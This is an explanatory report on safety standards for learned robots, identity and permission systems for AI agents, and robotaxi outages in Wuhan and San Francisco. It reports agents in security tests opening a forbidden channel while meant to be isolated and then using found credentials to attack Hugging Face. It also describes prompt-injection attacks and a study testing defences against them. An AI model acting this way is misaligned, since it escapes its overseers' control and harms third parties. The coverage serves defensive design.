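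The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots in homes and businesses, but had not published the revision by spring 2026. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the draft excludes industrial and medical uses and has no requirements for carrying people. It therefore seems to cover a robot that hands someone a drink, but may not cover one that hands them their pills and probably doesn't cover one that helps them out of bed.

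Neither standard deals properly with a machine that falls over when its power is cut. An emergency stop on a factory arm removes power and the arm locks, but a humanoid that loses power collapses, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. BSI, the British standards body, found that no ISO standard covered such robots in industry. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in factories. An IEEE (2025) report on humanoids named stability as one of three main gaps, along with how to classify the machines and how they interact with people.

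ISO began work on a standard for them, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea. By June 2026 the committee was reviewing a first full draft. Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the American trade association A3, said ISO aims to publish it around May 2028, which she called fast. Makers may have shipped well over 100,000 humanoids by then. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out household robots and robots that a person steers remotely, so it won't resolve the care home's question.

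China is moving faster and covering more. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The standards would cover testing, components, applications, safety and ethics, and would include grades for what a robot can do and a unique identifier for each machine. The comment period ended on 23 September. China has developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total, so its standards may become the usual ones. The number of standards is a poor measure of safety, since many of them will deal with terminology and interfaces. But agreed grades would help buyers judge a robot better than a demonstration video does, and identifiers would help a maker find every unit with the same fault.

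### European law from January 2027

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation binds anyone who sells a machine in Europe. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can keep selling machines they had already put on the market under the old rules.

Several requirements of the EU Machinery Regulation suit learned robots. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Neither the operator nor the machine itself may change a setting during learning if the change could create a hazard. The manufacturer must keep a log of safety software versions for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. Other requirements are awkward for humanoids. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, and it must not drop anything it is holding.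 A humanoid carrying a tray of glasses can't meet both requirements by cutting its power, because it could fall and drop the tray.

The strictest rule covers safety functions that use machine learning with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer can't approve these itself and must involve an independent body. It is unclear whether the rule also covers a model that learned in the factory and never changes afterwards. One consultancy, Cristal Standards (2025), thinks it does, because the rule depends on the capability, not on when the learning took place. If that reading is right, a learned person-detector needs outside approval, which a maker that uses an ordinary laser scanner can often avoid.

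The incentive is good because it pushes makers towards simple safety layers, but it also directs the closest scrutiny at the part engineers already understand. The model that decides how hot the bath should be officially has no safety function, and the manufacturer can assess it without outside help. The requirement to stay within a "defined task" could help if regulators reject definitions as broad as "assist residents".

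Until July 2026, robots were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved, not dropped. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, is more cautious and notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, but there are no agreed European standards for applying them to AI.

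The same law narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people. Software meant only for convenience or automation has no safety function, and the provider states what the software is for. The bath-running model seems like it could still qualify because its failure could endanger people, but that depends largely on whether regulators count a badly chosen temperature as a failure.

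### A proposal for grading robots

No existing scheme covers the learned model, the machine and its daily use together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, which researchers in mainland China and Hong Kong published in July 2026, proposes one with four layers. The model layer proposes actions and reports how uncertain it is. The system layer carries them out, with brakes, force limits and fallbacks that the model can't override. The evidence layer establishes what the tests and proofs support. The deployment layer checks that the robot is still operating in the conditions the evidence covers.

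The researchers started from driverless cars, which already have defined operating conditions, scenario tests and fallbacks, but they consider driving an incomplete model for general robots. Robots get open-ended instructions instead of a destination. They also have to handle objects whose weight, grip and fragility they don't know in advance, with contact that changes from moment to moment, whereas cars try not to touch anything. And although a car can usually pull over, a robot that is balancing or supporting a person may have no safe way to stop at once.

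On top of the layers they define six levels. For the drinks robot they might look like this:

- **T0:** The maker has a good video and no evidence fit for deployment.
- **T1:** The robot repeats a fixed route under hard limits on speed and force, and someone watches it all the time.
- **T2:** It performs selected skills alone, such as driving down the corridor, and stops after recognised faults, but staff must be ready to step in.
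- **T3:** It handles whole errands in tested corridors with tested cups, and asks for help before it gets into trouble.
- **T4:** It deals with a defined set of foreseeable failures without needing anyone immediately.
- **T5:** The operator keeps the evidence up to date as software, sites and tasks change, and withdraws permissions that the evidence no longer supports.

A level applies to one robot configuration doing one set of tasks in one kind of place, and the operator can lose it, for example after an unresolved accident. The weakest safety-critical part of the case limits how high the level can be. A robot with a very capable general model may therefore be at T1, while a less capable but thoroughly tested factory machine reaches T4. The step from T3 to T4 matters most for large fleets, because a thousand robots at T3 still need enough people standing by to respond to them.

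Researchers proposed the scheme and say it is not a certificate. It sets no thresholds, so two assessors could reasonably put the same robot at different levels. It is useful for now because it separates how capable a robot is from how well anyone has justified relying on it, two things that sales material tends to mix up.

The table sets out how far each established practice gets with a robot run by a learned model.

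| Practice | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Listing hazards and rating risks | The steps, and designing a hazard out before adding protection | A robot that takes any request has no complete list of hazards |
| Integrity and performance levels | Scanners, brakes and simple safety controllers | Nobody can yet calculate a failure rate for a learned model |
| Speed-and-distance stop | Works whatever chooses the arm's movements | Tasks that involve touching people; stops that block an exit |
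| Emergency stop that cuts power | Fixed arms and most wheeled robots | Robots that balance or are holding someone |
| Simple monitor that overrides the model | Limits on position, speed, force and temperature | Hazards with no fixed limit, such as the wrong pills; wrong assumptions about floors and loads |
| Search for hazards without a fault (ISO 21448) | The method | Its scope is road vehicles, and household requests have no natural boundary |
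| Safety case (UL 4600) | Combines proofs, tests and staff routines in one argument | Needs renewing after each model update; its writers may be too hopeful |
| Certificates against product standards | Industrial arms in workplaces | Care homes and homes in part; balancing robots until at least 2028 |

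## How an agent shows who it is and what it may do

A safety case for version 7 of the drinks robot's software helps the care home only if the robot in its corridor is the approved machine and runs version 7. When an unfamiliar delivery robot arrives at the front door of an apartment block, the computer that controls the door has less information than the care home does. It has to check four things that people often lump together as "identity".

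Identification means establishing which agent this is, and a number painted on a robot's side could be enough. Authentication means checking that the robot really is that one, since anyone can paint a number. Authorization means deciding what the robot may do, because a genuine robot from a well-known company may still not be allowed in the building. Attestation means signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of which software the robot is running. Attestation is needed because even a genuine robot with permission to enter could be running software that a thief installed.

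Software agents are harder to name than robots because an operator can copy an agent a thousand times in a minute, and each copy may exist for only a few seconds. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, tried to extend its list of human identity risks to agents and found that agents needed their own list, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The risks for agents include "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its permissions stay the same, and identities that remain usable after the operator has shut the agent down. A useful name probably has to identify the operator, the software version and the individual copy. A customer with a complaint needs to know the operator, and an engineer tracing a fault needs to know the version.

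### The web's certificate system

The web has had a working answer to identification and authentication for decades, across hundreds of millions of sites and billions of devices. A browser that has never visited a bank's site can tell in a fraction of a second whether it has reached the right one. The steps are these:

1. The bank creates a key pair, two linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but can't produce one.
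2. The bank applies to a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites. The authority gives the bank a random code to publish on its site, which tests whether the bank controls the address. It then signs a certificate containing the address, the bank's public key and an expiry date.
3. Another certificate vouches for the authority's own key, and this chain ends at a root certificate. Makers of browsers and phones choose which roots to trust and ship the list, typically well over a hundred, with their software.
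4. The authority enters the certificate in public logs that anyone can search.
5. When a browser connects, the site sends its certificate and signs data unique to that connection. The browser checks this signature, the address, the dates and every signature up to a root on its list. A copied certificate is useless without the private key.
6. If a thief gets the private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires.

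The system scales because the browser does nearly all the checking itself, without contacting a central office about each site. But a certificate shows only that whoever runs the site controls its address. Fraudsters routinely get valid certificates for lookalike addresses, even though the issuing authority has done its job correctly.

In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google's addresses, to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. Any trusted authority could vouch for any address, so one weak company endangered every site. The public logs were created in response, and Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to be logged since 2018. A bank that watches the logs can spot a certificate it never asked for, but only after an authority has issued it.

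Revocation has never worked well. Browsers used to ask the authority whether a certificate was still valid, but most accepted the certificate if no answer came. An attacker who controls the network can block the answer, so the check fails when it is needed. In 2012, the Google engineer Adam Langley compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. In a 2015 study, Yabing Liu and colleagues found that authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates that sites were still using, and that none of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation. The checks also let the authority see which sites each person visited. Partly for that reason, Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, shut down its checking service in 2025.

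Browsers now rely more on lists of revoked certificates that they download in advance, and the industry is making certificates expire sooner. The longest permitted lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and revocation doesn't work, the thief can use the certificate for half its lifetime on average. That is 100 days for a 200-day certificate and three days for the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt now offers.

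### Credentials that last minutes, and limited access

Many companies give their own software credentials that expire much sooner. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives an identity to each running program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this works for an agent. When a purchasing agent starts, the company's identity service verifies the program and issues a signed document with a name such as corp/agents/procurement. The document lasts minutes, and the service renews it automatically. Nobody has to store a password in a file, and a thief who copies the document can't use it for long.

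Credentials with short lifetimes have to be issued more often. Gartner forecasts 10 billion agents in 2030. If each renewed its identity every hour, issuers would have to sign about 2.8 million credentials a second, while Let's Encrypt issues about ten million certificates a day. Most agents won't run around the clock, and each company can issue its own identities, so the load is probably manageable. A more serious drawback is that if a fleet's issuer is down for longer than the fleet's credentials last, every robot loses its identity at about the same time. A robot in a lift without a signal can't renew its credential.

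A SPIFFE identity establishes which program is calling. To act for a person, an agent also needs that person's permission, and the usual standard for this is OAuth. A traveller who wants to share their calendar with the booking agent logs in at the calendar provider and approves "read events". The provider gives the agent an access token, a digital pass that allows it only to read events and might expire in an hour. The agent never sees the password, and the traveller can withdraw the permission without changing the password.

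Many people skip this and give the agent their password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the practice as common. When the traveller does this, the calendar's records show the agent's actions as the traveller's own. Many developers give agents permanent keys and leave those keys in files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. Ordinary tokens have a milder form of the same weakness, because they work for anyone who presents them. An extension to OAuth ties the token to the agent's private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it.

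The keys used to issue tokens need the most protection. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens, get into US federal email systems and take more than 60,000 messages from one agency. They did not have to break any individual password. The guidelines, which NIST (2026) finalised in September, cover how to protect such keys and verify tokens.

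Software makers also sign their updates. A robot that holds its maker's public key can refuse any update without a valid signature. The signature shows who released the update and that nobody altered it afterwards, but the update may still contain bugs or malicious code. The date bug that stopped a thousand drinks robots would have arrived with a valid signature. In 2020 the network-software company SolarWinds signed and shipped an update containing code that attackers had inserted, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

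Attestation shows what software an agent or robot is running now. Typically, a chip in the robot computes a hash of the software as it loads and signs the result. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the door can compare it with the approved value. For an AI agent, the fingerprint has to cover the model, the tools and the standing instructions, since changing any of them can change what the agent does. A company that rents its model through a cloud service can't fingerprint the model and has to rely on the provider.

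### A kettle, two agents and a robot at the door

Suppose Ana, who lives in flat 12, tells a shopping agent to buy a kettle for at most 60 euros, including delivery. The agent buys one and hires a delivery agent, which sends robot 417 to her building.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana instructs the shopping agent | Ana, with a key on her phone | One kettle, up to 60 euros, to flat 12, by Friday; hiring one delivery service | The rest of her money and accounts |
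| The shopping agent orders | The shopping agent, attaching Ana's permission | This kettle, for 48 euros | Any other purchase |
| The shopping agent hires the delivery agent | The shopping agent | Collecting parcel 4471 and taking it to flat 12, for up to 8 euros; sending one robot | Shopping, and Ana's card |
| The delivery agent sends the robot | The delivery agent | Carrying the parcel and entering the lobby and lift, Thursday 14:00 to 16:00 | Spending, and hiring anyone else |
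| The robot arrives | Robot 417 | Nothing new. It signs a random number that the door has just sent, which proves that it holds the right key | |

Authority should shrink each time an agent delegates a task. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) cites a formal treatment that requires this, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving a sub-agent only the tools and data its task needs. Each agent may do only what every signature above it in the chain allows. If Ana permits delivery until Friday and the delivery agent gives the robot permission until Sunday, the robot may enter only until Friday.

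Under this rule, the door should stay closed to robot 417. Ana gave permission to buy a kettle and have it delivered, but she did not mention the door. The delivery agent granted access to the lobby without having received that access itself. The authority to grant access starts with the building's owner, who lets residents admit visitors. A valid chain would have to run from the owner to Ana and then through both agents to the robot, and Ana's instruction would have to include admitting a delivery robot.

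Spending limits raise a different problem. If a faulty shopping agent hires ten delivery agents at up to 8 euros each, every link in every chain is within Ana's 60-euro limit, but the total could reach 80. Checking any one signature wouldn't catch this, so somebody, probably the payment service, has to keep a running total.

Existing standards cover parts of the chain. In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, an open standard that ties an agent's purchase to a person's signed authorization, so the kettle order is fairly well covered. Longer chains are not well covered. OAuth's token-exchange standard, from 2020, can list everyone who passed a request along, but under its rules the receiver should ignore the earlier parties when deciding on access. Transaction Tokens, a newer specification still in development, is meant to carry the narrowing permissions along the chain.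 No standard defines "enter the lobby" for doors from different makers. Ordinary consumers also have no established way to issue a credential to an agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on one, but NIST describes that work as early.

Cancelling permission is harder still. If Ana changes her mind at 13:50 and the door checks only signatures and dates, the robot still gets in at 14:00. She can't have the delivery agent's credentials revoked, because it works for thousands of other customers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that cancels single links in a chain of permission. An agent that several people use keeps its access as long as one independent chain remains valid. If someone hacked the shopping agent further up the chain at noon, the robot's credential would still be valid in form but might no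 longer be safe to accept, according to *Agent-ZTA* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants concluded that taking a hacked agent's machine offline may not be enough, because the agent can still have access to other services, and named credential revocation as an area that needs more work.

### What NIST has proposed

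NIST's standards bind few companies directly, but many follow them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper from February 2026, describes a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how to give an agent the minimum access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how an agent can prove that it acts for someone. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE, and others for creating and deleting accounts and for writing access rules.

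The paper concentrated on agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. Its first phase excluded external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not have covered the robot at Ana's door. That was a sensible place to start, but it postponed the case in which the parties have no prior relationship, which will be common in a large population of agents.

NIST received more than 600 responses and broadened its plans to include consumers. On 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary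 and revocable. People should step in when the risks are higher. What the agent is permitted to do should be separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't change.

These principles fit the kettle purchase well. A payment service that enforces the 60-euro limit already keeps permission separate from the agent's decisions, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* reports broad consensus that a model should not authorize its own actions. Involving people is harder to get right. NIST warned in its August post that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading. If Ana's agent asks her to approve every purchase, her approval will soon stop being a safeguard.

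The ten tenets are principles, so two companies could follow them all and still build doors and robots that can't read each other's credentials. NIST acknowledges that today's standards don't fully meet every tenet, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said at a conference that some respondents want new standards but more prefer to adapt existing ones, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

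### Two designs for agents that belong to strangers

Two research designs from 2026 try to make credentials work between organisations, but differ in whom the receiver has to rely on. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) adapts the web's certificate system. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority for its agents, and partners exchange the authorities' public keys, with no shared root. An authority can vouch only for its own organisation's agents, which removes the weakness that made the DigiNotar breach so damaging. A checkpoint outside the AI model examines the caller's signature and certificate, then the model, tools and instructions of the agent about to act, and finally each attempt to read or change data. It records the allowed actions in a signed log.

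Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations whose agents run offices like those of a university, and attacked the simulation in 14 ways. They worded each attack five ways and ran each wording three times on each of five AI models. A panel of AI models judged whether the defences had held. The table gives the share of attempts stopped for some of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence | All checks on |
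|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Caller presents an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Someone swaps in a different model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Caller submits an already processed transaction again | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
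| Document contains a hidden instruction | 51% | 52% |
| Agents combine private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The overall figure depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. The defense's success rate was 100% against eight of the 14 attacks, because a check written in ordinary code targets each of them specifically and doesn't depend on the model. It averaged about 63% against the other six. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks on (92%) as off (91%), and the checks took under a fifth of a millisecond per request, so performance is no reason to leave them out.

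Without such checks, the result depended on which model the agent ran. Two models never resisted the hidden instruction, while another resisted it 93% of the time. All five models tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so today's agents may well refuse more often. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested, though the judges rarely disagreed.

The attestation in this design has a major weakness because the machine that runs the agent also reports which software it runs, so whoever controls the machine can report anything. To fix this, Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware-backed reports but haven't built them. They also left out public certificate logs and any way of distributing revocations, and tested only the blocking of an entire partner organisation. The omitted parts have given the web the most trouble, and the evaluation can't show whether they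 would work for agents. Pairwise trust may not scale either. A thousand organisations that all deal with one another would need 499,500 key exchanges, whereas browsers use one shared list.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system meant to let strangers deal with each other without relying on any central party. Kroehl worries that the owner of a marketplace or consortium may publish admission rules and then bend them in private. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, runs the system. Each agent holds its own key and carries a signed envelope of permissions, and anyone can check the signature. In one example, an agent may place up to 20 orders an hour at a single shop, between 8:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, for three months.

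His remedy is a calculation that anyone can repeat from published data, and it comes out positive only if five conditions all hold. In the planned full version:

- 31 days have passed since the thresholds were fixed, without a valid veto
- at least 101 qualified organisations take part
- they form at least four independent clusters
- no organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight
- no cluster has more than 33%

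The system judges independence by who endorses whom. A hundred fake companies that all endorse one another would therefore count as a single cluster.

Repeating the calculation can confirm the arithmetic but not that the data were true. The filter for fake participants and the trust scores come from a registry that one company still runs. The five conditions measure how widely and independently organisations have adopted the convention. They don't determine whether a marketplace was right to refuse a particular agent, which depends on separate signed verdicts. The system has been live since March 2026 but has only dozens of registered agents. Nobody has tested it against a determined attack, and the network-wide calculation isn't yet in force.

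MolTrust's service also refuses a request when it can't reach the revocation list, whereas browsers let the connection proceed. An attacker therefore can't get a revoked credential accepted by blocking the check, but if the list is unavailable, every honest agent that needs the check is refused too.

The federation design suits universities or suppliers who already have contracts and can exchange keys. Kroehl's design would be more useful to competitors who share a marketplace but don't trust its operator. The owner of Ana's building would probably do better to accept the certificates of a few large delivery companies than to adopt either design, at least until the standards for longer chains are ready.

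### When the sender is genuine and the request is not

Knowing who sent a message is a good reason to trust it only if the sender meant to send it, and with agents that is often not the case. Suppose the page for Ana's kettle contains hidden text telling AI agents to order gift cards to another address. If the shopping agent falls for this prompt injection, the order carries a valid signature from a genuine agent working for a real customer. Attestation doesn't detect the attack, because the model, the tools and the standing instructions are unchanged. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who has none.

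Pankit Desai, who runs the security firm Sequretek, says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that an employee with permission for an action may still recognise that it falls outside the job, but that nobody can assume an agent will. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) turns this into a design rule for factories: a legitimate identity does not authorize every use of an asset.

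A narrow permission protects Ana better than a strong identity does. If the payment service checks the order against "one kettle, up to 60 euros, to flat 12", it will refuse the gift cards. It won't refuse a useless 59-euro kettle from the attacker's own shop, because that order matches her permission. She can lose at most 60 euros. In general, a hijacked agent can do only as much harm through its own credentials as they permit. Owners should therefore set permissions as if someone will eventually hijack the agent.

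Agents can also use valid credentials that were issued to someone else. Biometric Update's article on Kantara describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had set up a channel to communicate during security tests in which they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had found working Hugging Face credentials and passed on the access. A system that checked only whether the credentials were valid would have let them in.

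Hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI. A company's own tool is a hard case for identity checks because it has a legitimate name and usually a good reason to reach important systems. If Segal is right, better credentials for agents would not have prevented the theft by themselves, though narrower permissions for the tool might have made one step harder.

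A shop that knows which agent sent bad orders can block that agent and complain to its operator. This works only if the operator can't register the same agent under a new name. Kroehl's system tries to prevent that by attaching violations to the operator, so they carry over to each new registration.

### The privacy objection

Giving every agent one permanent identifier and requiring it everywhere would be the easiest way to stop agents from changing names, but if an agent works for only one person, its identifier can be used to track that person. If Ana's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a recruiter and a trade union, anyone who combines their records learns about her health, her job search and her politics without knowing her name. Whoever issues the identifiers could also shut a person out of much of daily life by refusing to issue one. Public logs of agents' names would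 create another privacy risk. The web's public certificate logs reveal every address that appears in a certificate, and a similar log for agents could expose a divorce lawyer's clients.

Defenders of agent identity can reply that accountability doesn't require a universal identifier. Ana's agent could show each shop a different one, so that a shop could recognise a returning customer but couldn't use the identifier to match its records with the pharmacy's. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, already allows this. Cryptographic techniques can also prove a single fact, such as that an agent acts for a verified adult who has authorized 60 euros, without revealing anything else. An issuer could keep a record linking the agent to Ana and disclose it only under a court order.

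The reply is convincing for shops but leaves two weaknesses. An issuer that keeps the link can leak or abuse it, and the action logs that make agents accountable also record what people do. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their certificates and logs may reveal relationships between organisations and that they haven't built controls for this. Kroehl stores only coded references in the permanent record and destroys the key when someone asks for erasure, so the record can no longer be tied to that person. This works only if nobody kept a copy of the key or the original data.

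The case for a fixed identifier is stronger for robots in shared spaces. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot needs to be able to report which robot it was, as they could report a car's number plate. China's plan for humanoid standards includes an identifier for each machine. A delivery robot's identifier can be traced to the delivery company without showing neighbours whose order the robot is carrying.

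## What agents and robots should do when something fails

Suppose robot 417 is in the lift with Ana's kettle when it loses its signal, and its credential expires between floors. If it stops there, it blocks the building's only lift, but if it carries on to flat 12, it will be moving around the building without permission. The best response is probably to leave the lift at the next floor, park against the wall and wait. Engineers have to choose the response before the robot goes into service, because the robot can't contact anyone from inside the lift.

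### Ways to fail

A system is fail-safe if a failure puts it into a state that harms nobody, even though it stops doing its job. Train brakes work this way. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so they come on by themselves if the pipe bursts.

A system is fail-operational if it keeps doing its job after a failure, at least for long enough to finish safely. An airliner that loses one of its two engines has to keep flying, because it can't stop safely in the air. Fail-operational designs cost more, since engineers have to provide a second way of doing everything essential that won't fail for the same reason as the first.

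Graceful degradation means giving up part of the job and keeping the rest. A driverless taxi with a dirty sensor might slow to 30 km/h, finish its trip and accept no new passengers.

A minimal-risk condition is the safest state a machine can reach when it can no longer operate normally. For a driverless taxi, that usually means being parked out of traffic.

The safe state depends on the hazard. When the power fails, the lock on a fire exit should open and the lock on a medicine cupboard should stay shut.

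"When in doubt, stop" is a good rule for a factory arm behind a fence, because the arm does no harm while it stands still, can stop from any position, and has a technician nearby. A driverless taxi on a fast road may meet none of these conditions. The rule also depends on only a few machines stopping at once.

Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car has to reach a minimal-risk condition without a human driver, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. The standard doesn't settle how safe a minimal-risk condition has to be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum safety requirement. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

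### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 20:57 on 31 March, police in Wuhan began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go robotaxis, which the Chinese internet company Baidu operates, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*. More than 100 had stopped, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, as the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of them, but police reported no injuries.

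Passengers could open the doors, but many were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that another made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before reaching customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a safe place. Other passengers said they waited between 90 minutes and nearly two hours.

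Police attributed the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage to a "system malfunction" and gave no details. An automated message in one car gave the network as the cause. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) presents the broken link as fact and adds that losing the connection triggered a programmed stop on the spot.

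One passenger's account fits that explanation. His car stood on the overpass for nearly two hours and then drove itself to the hard shoulder. It could probably have done that at the start, so something other than a motor or sensor failure seems to have kept it in the lane.

Reports also differ on the size of the Wuhan fleet. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts it at about 400 cars, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000. If the larger figure is right, most of the fleet may have kept running, and the stopped cars probably shared something the others didn't, such as a server or a part of the city.

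Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day and resumed it in early August in three districts, mostly on suburban roads. By early September the company had still not published the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that the visible changes in other cities were new paint and a card in each car showing where to find the emergency door pull and escape hammer. The card could help a passenger get out of a stopped car, but it would not keep the car from stopping in a fast lane.

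Beijing suspended new permits for driverless cars, and three ministries told cities to check their own schemes. In July China approved a mandatory safety standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires an automated car to drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person, and regulates when and how the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). 王 describes a June draft that allowed remote assistance but barred cars from depending on it to drive. A car that lost its connection would have to reach a safe stop by itself.

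That rule addresses the most likely cause of the Wuhan stoppage. But a standard for individual cars doesn't limit how many may stop at the same time. 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that makes this point. Dozens of cars stopping together can create a hazard for the whole city, even when stopping would be right for one car alone.

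### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also ask a person at Waymo to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road.

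More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Staff or emergency crews had to move cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City officials said Waymo once took almost an hour to respond.

Nothing in the cars had broken, and Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure". Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and kept them as the fleet grew.

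Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then changed the software so that it alerts cars to regional power cuts and has them cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has per car, or when it would have more capacity.

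Smith guesses at what else went wrong. The cars may have rejected the remote staff's advice. Or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free a particular car before those behind it could move.

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

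After the Independence Day fireworks, crowds leaving by car brought San Francisco's traffic to a standstill. Some Waymo cars caught in the jam apparently ran out of charge and stopped in the road, according to Trock (2026) in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to reach and clear them. Two other Waymo cars caught fire after driving over small fireworks. One had a passenger, who got out unhurt.

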